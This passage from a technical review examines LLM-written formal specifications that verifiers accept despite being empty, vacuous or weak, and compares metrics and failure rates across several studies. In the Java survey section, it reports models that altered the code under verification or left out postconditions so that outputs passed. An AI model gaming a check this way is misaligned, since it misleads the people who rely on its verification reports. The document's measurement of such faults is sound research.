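If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the example doesn't count. A contradictory precondition makes the first formula true for every output, including wrong ones, so PostCorr is perfect. But PostComp and PreCorr are both 0, which reveals the contradiction.

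Misu and colleagues illustrate the scores with `changeCase`, a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification, which the verifier accepted:

```java
/*@ requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
  @ ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
  @     ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
  @*/
```

For the input "b", the postcondition accepts the right output, "B", but it also accepts "Q". For an upper-case input, it accepts any output. Both faults lower PostComp. The precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+", which lowers PreCorr. An agent that sees these scores can tell that it should strengthen the postcondition and relax the precondition. No character makes `changeCase` fail, so PreComp does not apply.

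### Mutating the program or the specification

An older test changes the program instead of its output. It makes many mutants of the code, each with a small fault, and counts how many the verifier rejects under the existing specification. FormalBench, a collection of Java methods for testing specification writers, uses this count as its completeness rate. Misu and colleagues calculated it for `changeCase` with 33 mutants.

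| Specification | Completeness rate |
|---|---|
| Postcondition "true" | 0.09 |
| The model's specification | 0.36 |
| The model's specification without its precondition | 0.39 |
| An exact postcondition for every branch | 0.94 |

The rate ranks these specifications sensibly, but it gives an agent little help in improving them. Removing the faulty precondition raises the rate by only 0.03, and even that gain is accidental, because it comes from a mutant in which the verifier could not prove a range check. The empty specification's rate of 0.09 comes from the same kind of failure. The exact specification cannot reach 1 because two of the mutants behave just like the original, and an agent that didn't know this might keep trying to improve it.

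Misu and colleagues also compared both methods with human judgement. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications, and Spec-Harness matched their overall verdict on 67. FormalBench's rate was defined for only 55 of the 100, but on those it agreed with the students' completeness ratings better than PostComp did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.45, so it seems better for ranking specifications. It seems worse for repairing them, since only 27% of the mutants it counted as caught failed because the postcondition ruled out their behaviour. The rest caused timeouts or other verification errors.

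A tool can also mutate the specification and leave the code alone, as IronSpec, the source of PocketFlow's third gate, does. Suppose `Largest` correctly starts at `a[0]`, and its only postcondition is "every element is at most m". The tool adds the clause `m in a` and runs Dafny again. If the same code still verifies, perhaps with an extra invariant, the original specification was weaker than it could have been. A person can then decide whether the new clause is part of the requirement.

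That decision matters because the code may be wrong. If `Largest` starts at 0, verification fails when `m in a` is added but still succeeds when `m >= 0` is added. A tool that kept every stronger clause the code could satisfy would keep `m >= 0` and so build the code's mistake into the specification.

### Giving the scores to an agent

Misu and colleagues tested whether agents write better specifications when they can see the four scores. They used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and their own agent, VeriAct. Each agent could run the verifier in both conditions but Spec-Harness in only one. The tests used for feedback shared no input-output pairs with the tests that determined the final result.

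The table shows the share of tasks whose specification the verifier accepted, and the share whose specification was good, meaning that the verifier accepted it and both postcondition scores were at least 0.75. Each benchmark had 120 Java methods.

| Benchmark and agent | Good, without feedback | Good, with feedback | Accepted, without feedback | Accepted, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench, Claude Code | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
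| SpecGenBench, Codex | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| SpecGenBench, VeriAct | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| FormalBench sample, Claude Code | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| FormalBench sample, Codex | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
| FormalBench sample, VeriAct | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

All six comparisons show gains with the feedback, but only Codex's two gains and Claude Code's gain on SpecGenBench are statistically significant. Each agent ran only once per task. Acceptance usually fell, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove and the agents had only ten tool calls. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that reached the target scores but did not verify. Tasks also took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long.

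Codex improved its precondition scores too, although its instructions mentioned only the postcondition. It gained more than VeriAct, which Misu and colleagues had designed around the feedback and ran on the same model. The feedback therefore seems to help even without a specially built agent.

### Running the specification as a program

Another way to check an example, besides proof, is to run the postcondition as code. Many postconditions contain quantifiers over a limited range, such as "for every position k in the list", which a program can check with a loop. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Post2Exe, which translates Verus postconditions into executable Rust. It translated 85% of the postconditions in the paper's benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems. People reviewed the rest, which included conditions over unlimited ranges.

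An executable postcondition gives a definite result on each example, so there are no failed proofs to interpret. Post2Exe can therefore check postconditions against thousands of wrong outputs. To produce these outputs, Xie and colleagues had a language model write five plausible but faulty versions of each program, and kept the versions that passed some but not all of the tests. They made more faulty versions with a mutation tool. When the faulty programs did not yield enough wrong outputs, they altered the correct outputs directly.

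These tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark's own specifications, which an agent had drafted and people had reviewed. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either -1 or at least 0, so it accepted outputs such as [-9, -8]. Post2Exe can also catch a weak specification that passes the ensures-binding gate. Vempaty and colleagues describe a named predicate that should define the largest element but accepts any non-negative number. For the input [5, 3, 7] and the wrong output 0, the predicate returns true, which reveals the mistake.

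*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) runs both preconditions and postconditions for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. A simplified example asks for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0. A postcondition that requires only that the number be at the returned position accepts 3 for the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], although the right answer is 1. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before it rejects this valid list because 20 repeats.

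Besides the site's official tests, Agarwal and colleagues used "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break one another's solutions. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed every official test. The measured success rate also fell steadily as the researchers added more tests and varied them more, so a short test suite can make specifications look better than they are. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures found by running the specifications.

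These papers define completeness differently. Xie and colleagues call a specification complete if it rejects every wrong result, while Agarwal and colleagues call that property soundness and use "completeness" for accepting every right result.

### Why a failed proof is weak evidence

If a trusted specification already exists, the strictest test is to prove that the new one means the same:

∀i, o: S_new(i, o) ⟺ S_ref(i, o)

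Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, compared this test with one based on examples, which they call Coins. They wrote specifications by hand for 164 beginner-level Python problems in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Six language models then wrote their own specifications for the same problems. In Coins, a model tries to prove that a specification accepts each of the right outputs, which average 756 per problem. It also tries to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs.

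For 29 problems, both the human-written specification and a model-written one passed all the tests. A model could prove the two equivalent in only nine cases (31.0%). In three more, it proved that one specification implied the other, and in the remaining 17 it proved neither implication.

This does not mean that 69% of the models' specifications were wrong. The share that a prover confirms is

share proved = share truly equivalent × chance of finding the proof

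The share of equivalent pairs could be anywhere from 31%, if the prover found every proof that exists, to 100%, if it found only 31% of them. A successful proof shows that a pair is equivalent, because Rocq checks it, but a failed attempt may mean that the specification is wrong, the prover is weak or the proof is unusually hard. Yang and colleagues read the three pairs that had a proof in only one direction and judged all three equivalent.

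Other results suggest that the prover was weak. The same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was the best prover tested, but it could confirm all the right outputs for only 50 of the 164 human specifications, even though experts had written and reviewed them. Proofs about particular values are also generally easier than equivalence proofs, which have to cover every input. A counterexample would be much stronger evidence of a difference than a failed proof. If one specification accepts 8 for [5, 3, 7] and the other rejects it, they are not equivalent.

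The same ambiguity affects the wrong outputs in Coins, which counts a wrong output as rejected if the model either judges that the specification rejects it or fails to prove that the specification accepts it. For all six models, the wrong outputs removed none of the specifications that had passed on the right outputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that passing many right examples usually means that a specification is precise, at least for simple problems. But the specification "true" passes any number of right examples, and the test on wrong outputs may have missed some weak specifications.

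### Comparing code, specification and description

Clover, a method that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, can be used when there is no trusted specification to compare with. It checks whether the code, its formal annotations and its description in ordinary language agree. The verifier can compare the code with the annotations, but comparisons with the description depend on language models.

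*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses Clover's protocol to check whether a specification matches a description. One model rewrites the description to mirror the specification, and another judges whether the two versions mean the same thing. The researchers also translate the specification alone into Python and run the result on existing tests.

The "equivalence score" was proposed because Clover's language-model judgements were considered too unreliable for comparing the code with the specification. Dafny first has to prove that the code meets the specification. It then has to prove that any value satisfying the specification equals the method's result. If a method returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a, the second proof fails because many other values also satisfy the specification.

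Only 61.29% of the programs in Clover's benchmark passed this test, but some of the failures may be false alarms. For example, Zeng and colleagues flag as incomplete a specification for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. The specification lacks a clause stating that the array's length stays the same, but Dafny arrays cannot change length, so the clause would add nothing. The test also penalises specifications that deliberately allow several answers, such as one that accepts any position where a number occurs.

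A more serious problem is that a specification can score well by matching faulty code. "The larger of 0 and the greatest element" would pass because it exactly describes what the faulty `Largest` returns. When Zeng and colleagues asked models to write code and specification together, the pairs that matched often described a simplified program that did not meet the requirement.

They therefore add a back-translation like claimcheck's, except that the user reads the result. An accurate translation of the specification just mentioned would be "returns the largest element, or 0 if every element is negative". Anyone who wanted the largest element would probably notice the second half. But a translator could also write only "returns the largest element", which would hide the mistake. In one evaluation by Zeng and colleagues, a model judging another model's translations approved 82.98% of them.

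### Where the expected answers come from

Tests on examples can similarly miss some faults in a specification. The table gives the results of testing three faulty specifications of `Largest`, and the full one, on five examples.

| List and output | Right verdict | "m equals m" | "Every element is at most m" | "The larger of 0 and the greatest element" | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
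| [5, 3, 7] gives 7 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| [5, 3, 7] gives 8 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| [5, 3, 7] gives 0 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| [-3, -1] gives -1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| [-3, -1] gives 0 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

On [5, 3, 7], the implementation-derived specification "the larger of 0 and the greatest element" accepts the right answer and rejects both wrong ones, including the 8 that exposes the weak specification. Testing more wrong outputs for this list would not reveal the flaw, since the specification allows only 7. The flaw appears only on the list of negative numbers, where the correct answer under the requirement is -1 but the specification allows only 0.

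SpecRL's reward counts whatever the code returns as correct. If a tool generates tests this way from the faulty code, the last two verdicts in the table reverse. The implementation-derived specification then passes all five examples, and the full specification fails two. An agent using these tests as feedback would learn to replace the correct specification with the faulty one.

Spec-Harness gets its expected answers this way, by running each benchmark's reference implementation. Misu and colleagues also gave every class and method a neutral name, so that models had to work from the code rather than guess a method's purpose from its name. Their scores therefore measure how fully a specification describes what the code does. This is reasonable for a benchmark whose code is known to be correct, but in an ordinary project the only implementation available may be the one that needs checking.

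Other projects are better protected against wrong expected outputs. Xie and colleagues also take expected outputs from a program, but that program had already passed the contest sites' hidden tests. Agarwal and colleagues use the contest's own tests and hacks, so their answers do not depend on the code that will later be checked against the specification. Coins can work without an implementation if a user supplies right and wrong examples along with the requirement.

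Tests with correct expected answers can still miss a fault if their inputs don't expose it. The list [5, 3, 7] makes the faulty `Largest` run every line and take both outcomes of its `if` test, so a tool that measures how much of the code the tests run would not show that a negative number is missing. The tester has to work out from the requirement, which uses the word "integers", that negative numbers need testing and that the expected answer is -1.

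## How often verified results are vacuous or weak

Researchers have run checks like these on thousands of specifications and programs that a verifier had accepted. Reported failure rates range from a few per cent to more than 90%, largely because the researchers counted different faults in different collections.

### Accepted without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues report the highest rate. They rebuilt a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In this pipeline, a language model solves a programming problem in Dafny, Dafny verifies the solution, and the compiler turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten solutions for every problem in three benchmarks: HumanEval, which has 164 short exercises, and the larger and harder LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench v6.

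| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
| Accepted, but with no postcondition | 94.7% | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| Accepted, and a postcondition names a specification predicate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted, but failed the benchmark's tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

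The last three rows are percentages of the accepted solutions. For LiveCodeBench, the paper reports that 89.4% had no postcondition, but its counts show that 1,058 of the 9,731 accepted solutions had one, which leaves 89.1% without. The last row is also calculated from the paper's counts and excludes 292 accepted solutions that never reached the tests.

The prompt explains much of this. Its worked example is a method with no postcondition, followed by a `Main` method full of tests. For `Largest`, such a test would look like this:

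```dafny
method Main() {
  var m := Largest([5, 3, 7]);
  expect m == 7;
}
```

The `expect` line resembles the `assert` line in Faria and colleagues' tests, but Dafny has to prove only the `assert`. During verification it assumes that an `expect` condition holds, and the compiled program checks the condition when it runs. If `Largest` has no `ensures` clause, Dafny rejects `assert m == 7` because it can't infer the value of `m`. It accepts `expect m == 7` and would also accept `expect m == 8`, although the program would then stop with an error.

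When a method lacks a postcondition, Dafny does not have to prove anything about its answer, so more than a third of the accepted solutions to the harder problems could give wrong answers or otherwise fail the tests. The failure rate on HumanEval is low, but it rises from 6.5% to 21.8% under a stricter set of tests for the same exercises.

The 94.7% therefore describes one pipeline and reflects the habit of reporting Dafny's acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. It does not show how often Claude leaves out a postcondition when asked for one. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the pipeline, which was never meant to prove the answers correct. They did not rerun the problems with a postcondition in the worked example, so the exact contribution of the prompt is unknown.

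The 1.9% needs even more careful interpretation because it counts only solutions that pass the ensures-binding gate, which requires a postcondition to name a predicate from the specification file. On HumanEval, another 3.4% of accepted solutions had postconditions that named no such predicate, though some of these may be good conditions written out in full. The share of accepted solutions with any postcondition was 5.3% on HumanEval and 10.9% on LiveCodeBench, but the share that passed the gate hardly differed. This is consistent with the gate's result depending more on the prompt's conventions than on the problem's difficulty.

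Solutions with a postcondition also passed the tests less often than those without one, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. Claude chose when to write postconditions and may have done so more often on difficult problems, so these differences don't show that writing them makes the code worse.

### When every proof refers to the specification

Vempaty and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 in their own pipeline, VCG, where one agent writes the specification, another writes the implementation, and the software rejects any component that fails the gate. All 18,008 components that VCG verified across five benchmarks therefore name a specification predicate, compared with 1.9% when the same model worked under different rules.

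To check whether those predicates expressed the intended behavior, the researchers translated verified programs into Rust and ran hidden tests on them. They used Rust because that setup requires every component of a program to be verified.

| | MBPP-Rust | LeetCode problems in VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Every component verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |
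| Failures as a share of all generated programs | 5.96% | 3.33% |

The benchmark with the higher failure rate among verified programs has the lower rate among all programs, because far fewer of its programs were fully verified.

A weak or mistaken specification is only one possible cause of these 353 failures. The translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that converts the test inputs, or the benchmark's expected answer could also be wrong. The components could each meet their specifications but fail to solve the problem together. A program could also run out of time, as many of AxDafny's verified programs did. Vempaty and colleagues do not break their failures down by cause, so 11.48% and 14.82% are not rates of bad specifications.

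Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good specification either, because correct and faulty programs both satisfy "m equals m". On VeriContest, 1,316 of the fully verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues ran these through the benchmark's full end-to-end check, which also examines the precondition and uses Post2Exe to test the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) passed.

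The other 781 programs had a proof and passed their tests, but their specifications failed the check. They outnumber the programs that failed the hidden tests by more than three to one. Some may have failed only because of the precondition, so not all 781 postconditions are necessarily weak. Even so, testing the code misses many problems that testing the specification finds.

The 535 successes are 7.8% of all 6,870 attempts. The comparable figures in VeriContest are 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. VCG had a different budget and could repair its proofs, so the gap does not show how much its design helped.

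The 27% failure rate from the internal audit of an earlier version of VCG is less certain than these figures. The paper gives neither the number of components audited nor the individual results, and Vempaty and colleagues say both are needed to validate the estimate. Nobody has assessed how many of the rejected components had an inadequate postcondition.

### Nearly 15,000 Java specifications

Misu and colleagues carried out the largest survey of this kind. They tested six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on writing JML specifications for 782 existing Java methods from the benchmarks SpecGenBench and FormalBench. Each model ran with 11 prompts from three earlier projects. The survey also included Houdini and Daikon, two older tools that do not use language models. The verifier accepted 14,936 of the roughly 53,000 total attempts.

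Of the accepted specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and 1,888 of these were just the original method without any annotations. In 840 specifications (5.6%), the model had changed the code. In most of these it had rewritten the method body, so the verifier's approval applied to a different program. Some outputs had both faults, and 25.7% had at least one.

| Source of the specification | Accepted | No postcondition | Changed code |
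|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGen prompts | 4,552 | 33.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoSpec prompts | 4,476 | 35.7% | 0.1% |
| FormalBench prompts | 5,159 | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Houdini | 556 | 16.7% | 0% |
| Daikon | 193 | 21.2% | 0% |
| All | 14,936 | 22.7% | 5.6% |

All three prompt families ran on the same six models and the same methods, yet the share without a postcondition varies from 2.6% to 35.7%. One likely reason is the wording of the prompts. Another may be the number of repair rounds, since SpecGen and AutoSpec allowed up to ten and the FormalBench prompts only three. Repeated repair weakened the specifications in ATLAS and may have done the same here. The survey does not separate the effect of wording from that of repair.

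Acceptance by the verifier can be misleading. When the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was given AutoSpec's prompt and no examples, the verifier accepted its output for 255 of 662 FormalBench methods (38.5%), but all 255 outputs were the bare Java method with no specification. The verifier rejected every specification the model wrote.

Misu and colleagues then used Spec-Harness to check whether each postcondition accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Of 14,934 specifications, 35.6% met both thresholds. That total leaves out two specifications for a method whose output their software could not read, but it includes specifications with no postcondition or with changed code, which automatically score 0. Excluding those automatic zeros, about 48% met both thresholds.

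Specifications failed more often by accepting wrong outputs than by rejecting right ones. While 65.2% accepted enough of the right outputs, only 40.1% rejected enough of the wrong ones. Some 18.9% accepted every right output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. None of these were among the specifications that scored 0, so in total 44.6% of the specifications the verifier accepted were empty, described altered code or excluded very little.

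The 35.6% is an estimate, because Spec-Harness used only five test inputs per method and its results did not always match human ratings. For instance, it cannot represent some updates to arrays, which lowers the scores of specifications that describe those updates.

### Contradictions from an older tool

Houdini had the most specifications accepted on both benchmarks, 94.2% on SpecGenBench and 66.9% on FormalBench. But its specifications met the standard for only 2% of the SpecGenBench methods and almost none of the FormalBench methods.

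This happens because Houdini generates a large number of candidate clauses from templates and deletes only those that the verifier refutes. The verifier can refute a postcondition that the code violates, but it assumes the precondition holds when it checks a method, so it never refutes a precondition. Candidates such as x > 0 and x < 0 can therefore both survive, and together they rule out every input. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests.

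Those proofs are vacuous, like the proof of `Largest` for a list that is both empty and non-empty. They also show that the problem can arise without a language model. Any method that generates specifications and keeps whatever the verifier accepts can end up with contradictory ones.

Daikon runs the program and generalises from the values it records. For a method that computes absolute values, a typical postcondition covered only three recorded inputs, and for each of them it allowed any of the three recorded results. This postcondition is true, but it does not restrict the result for any other input.

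### Do newer models avoid the problem?

Most of the models in the survey were old by the time Misu and colleagues published it. Their experiment with coding agents, described in the previous section, used newer models and allows a rough comparison. When Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol without feedback from Spec-Harness, about 68% of the SpecGenBench specifications that the verifier accepted met the bar.

On the FormalBench sample, the share was only 34% for both Codex and Claude Code. With feedback, it rose to 59% for Codex and 61% for Claude Code. Using a newer model did not by itself prevent weak specifications on the harder benchmark. These percentages cover only accepted specifications, and Claude Code had far fewer accepted specifications with feedback than without.

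### When somebody supplies the intended contract

The rates are much lower if the model starts from a statement of what the function should do. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier suited to programs that manipulate memory directly. Each function came with its intended behaviour, given as an English description, as formal preconditions and postconditions, or as formal conditions with extra details that the proof needs.

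At least two researchers compared each output's contract (its preconditions and postconditions) with the intended one. Of the 2,727 outputs, 116 (4.3%) had a weakened contract. English descriptions led to 114 of these, a rate of 12.5%, while the other 2 were among the 1,818 outputs for which the models received a formal contract. Another 90 outputs changed the contract in other ways, usually by duplicating or omitting part of it.

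These rates cover all outputs, including the majority that VeriFast rejected. The share of weakened contracts among the 855 outputs it accepted could be anywhere from 0 to 13.6%, the maximum if it accepted every weakened contract. The researchers' initial agreement on their judgements was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, mainly because the English descriptions were open to interpretation.

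A model that preserves a contract also preserves its weaknesses. Fan and colleagues give the example of a function that adds a value to the end of a linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next. Under its contract, the function must return a list without loops when given a list without loops. A function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy this contract, because it doesn't require the new value to be in the list. The contract may still be enough for VeriFast's usual purpose of ruling out memory errors.

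### What training changes

Yan and colleagues trained their Dafny models on existing code and measured how often the models wrote a specification at least as strong as a reference. They count only specifications that Dafny accepted, so dividing this rate by the acceptance rate gives the share of accepted specifications that were at least as strong as the reference. The table shows this share for their 14-billion-parameter model.

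| Programs and training | Accepted | Accepted and at least as strong as the reference | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar programs, rewarded for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| Familiar programs, also rewarded for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |
| Interacting functions, before reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 4.7% | 57% |
| Interacting functions, after reinforcement learning | 14.0% | 7.7% | 55% |

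Rewarding stronger specifications made the accepted ones much more informative on familiar programs. On programs with several interacting functions, reinforcement learning produced more accepted specifications, but the proportion of these that matched the reference stayed about the same.

The remaining specifications are not all weak. Dafny may fail to prove that one specification implies another, and a specification can be stronger than the reference in one respect and weaker in another. Few of them seem to have been empty after the second kind of training. In a small trial on six common Python bugs translated into Dafny, the model wrote a substantial specification every time. Dafny accepted the specification in three cases and rejected the faulty code in the other three.

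This is compatible with the high rates of missing postconditions elsewhere, because Yan and colleagues had penalised their model for omitting postconditions, whereas the worked example in Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula's prompt encouraged leaving them out. Even so, acceptance in the six-bug trial was not always a good sign. The model often made a hidden precondition explicit, such as a non-zero divisor. This helps a reader, but if the requirement says what should happen when the divisor is zero, the precondition lets the code pass verification without doing it.

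### Why the rates do not combine

The table collects the main measurements, with some from earlier sections that cover other languages.

| Source | Language and models | What the rate is a share of | Fault counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, rebuilt pipeline | Dafny; Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,625 accepted HumanEval solutions | No postcondition | 94.7% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, own pipeline | Dafny, translated to Rust; Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,545 fully verified VeriContest programs | Failed hidden tests | 14.8% |
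| Vempaty and colleagues, own pipeline | As above | 1,316 of those programs that passed the tests | Failed the full end-to-end check | 59.3% |
| Misu and colleagues | JML; six models and two older tools | 14,936 accepted specifications | No postcondition | 22.7% |
| Misu and colleagues | As above | 14,934 accepted specifications | Below the bar for right and wrong outputs | 64.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | C with VeriFast; three models | 2,727 outputs, accepted or not | Contract weaker than intended | 4.3% |
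| Yan and colleagues | Dafny; trained 14-billion-parameter model | Accepted specifications for familiar programs | Not shown to be as strong as the reference | 36% |
| *SWE-PROOF* | Nagini, Velvet and Lean; Claude Opus 4.8 | Specifications the agent wrote for real bug reports | Left out required behaviour | 42.5% |
| Faria and colleagues | Dafny; Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 110 programs with refined tests | Not equivalent to an expert's specification | 3.6% |

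Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they measure different faults. A missing postcondition makes a proof vacuous. A specification that fails to meet Misu and colleagues' standard may still rule out much wrong behaviour, and a program that fails a hidden test may have an excellent specification. Faria and colleagues' four mismatches were not cases of weak specifications.

The choice of denominator can matter just as much. The 3,395 Java specifications without a postcondition are 22.7% of those the verifier accepted but only 6.4% of all attempts. Misu and colleagues point to a more extreme case in FormalBench's published results. CodeLlama-34B's specifications had a completeness rate of 100%, but that rate covers only the 0.1% of them that the verifier accepted.

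Small samples are a further difficulty. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a 90.91% verification rate in Dafny for the open model Gemma 4-31B. That is 10 problems out of 11, so a single problem changes the rate by about nine percentage points. Because a trivial specification can pass, Erfan and colleagues also run the programs on test cases from a competitive programming site, but the 90.91% reflects only Dafny's verification.

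Even with one agreed definition and a large sample, the rate would depend on how hard the proofs are. Suppose that a share e of a model's outputs have no postcondition and always verify, while the others verify with probability p. Then

share of accepted outputs with no postcondition = e / (e + (1 − e) × p)

If e is 10% and the proofs are easy, with p at 90%, then 11% of accepted results have empty specifications. On harder problems, with p at 25%, the share rises to 31%, because the verifier rejects more of the serious attempts while the model leaves out postconditions just as often. A high share of empty specifications among accepted results can therefore mean either that the model often writes them or that it rarely proves its other specifications.

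None of these collections is a random sample of how people use the tools. The Java figure of 22.7% is an average over the prompts Misu and colleagues chose. It would have been 2.6% with only the FormalBench prompts, and 34.6% with only the SpecGen and AutoSpec prompts.
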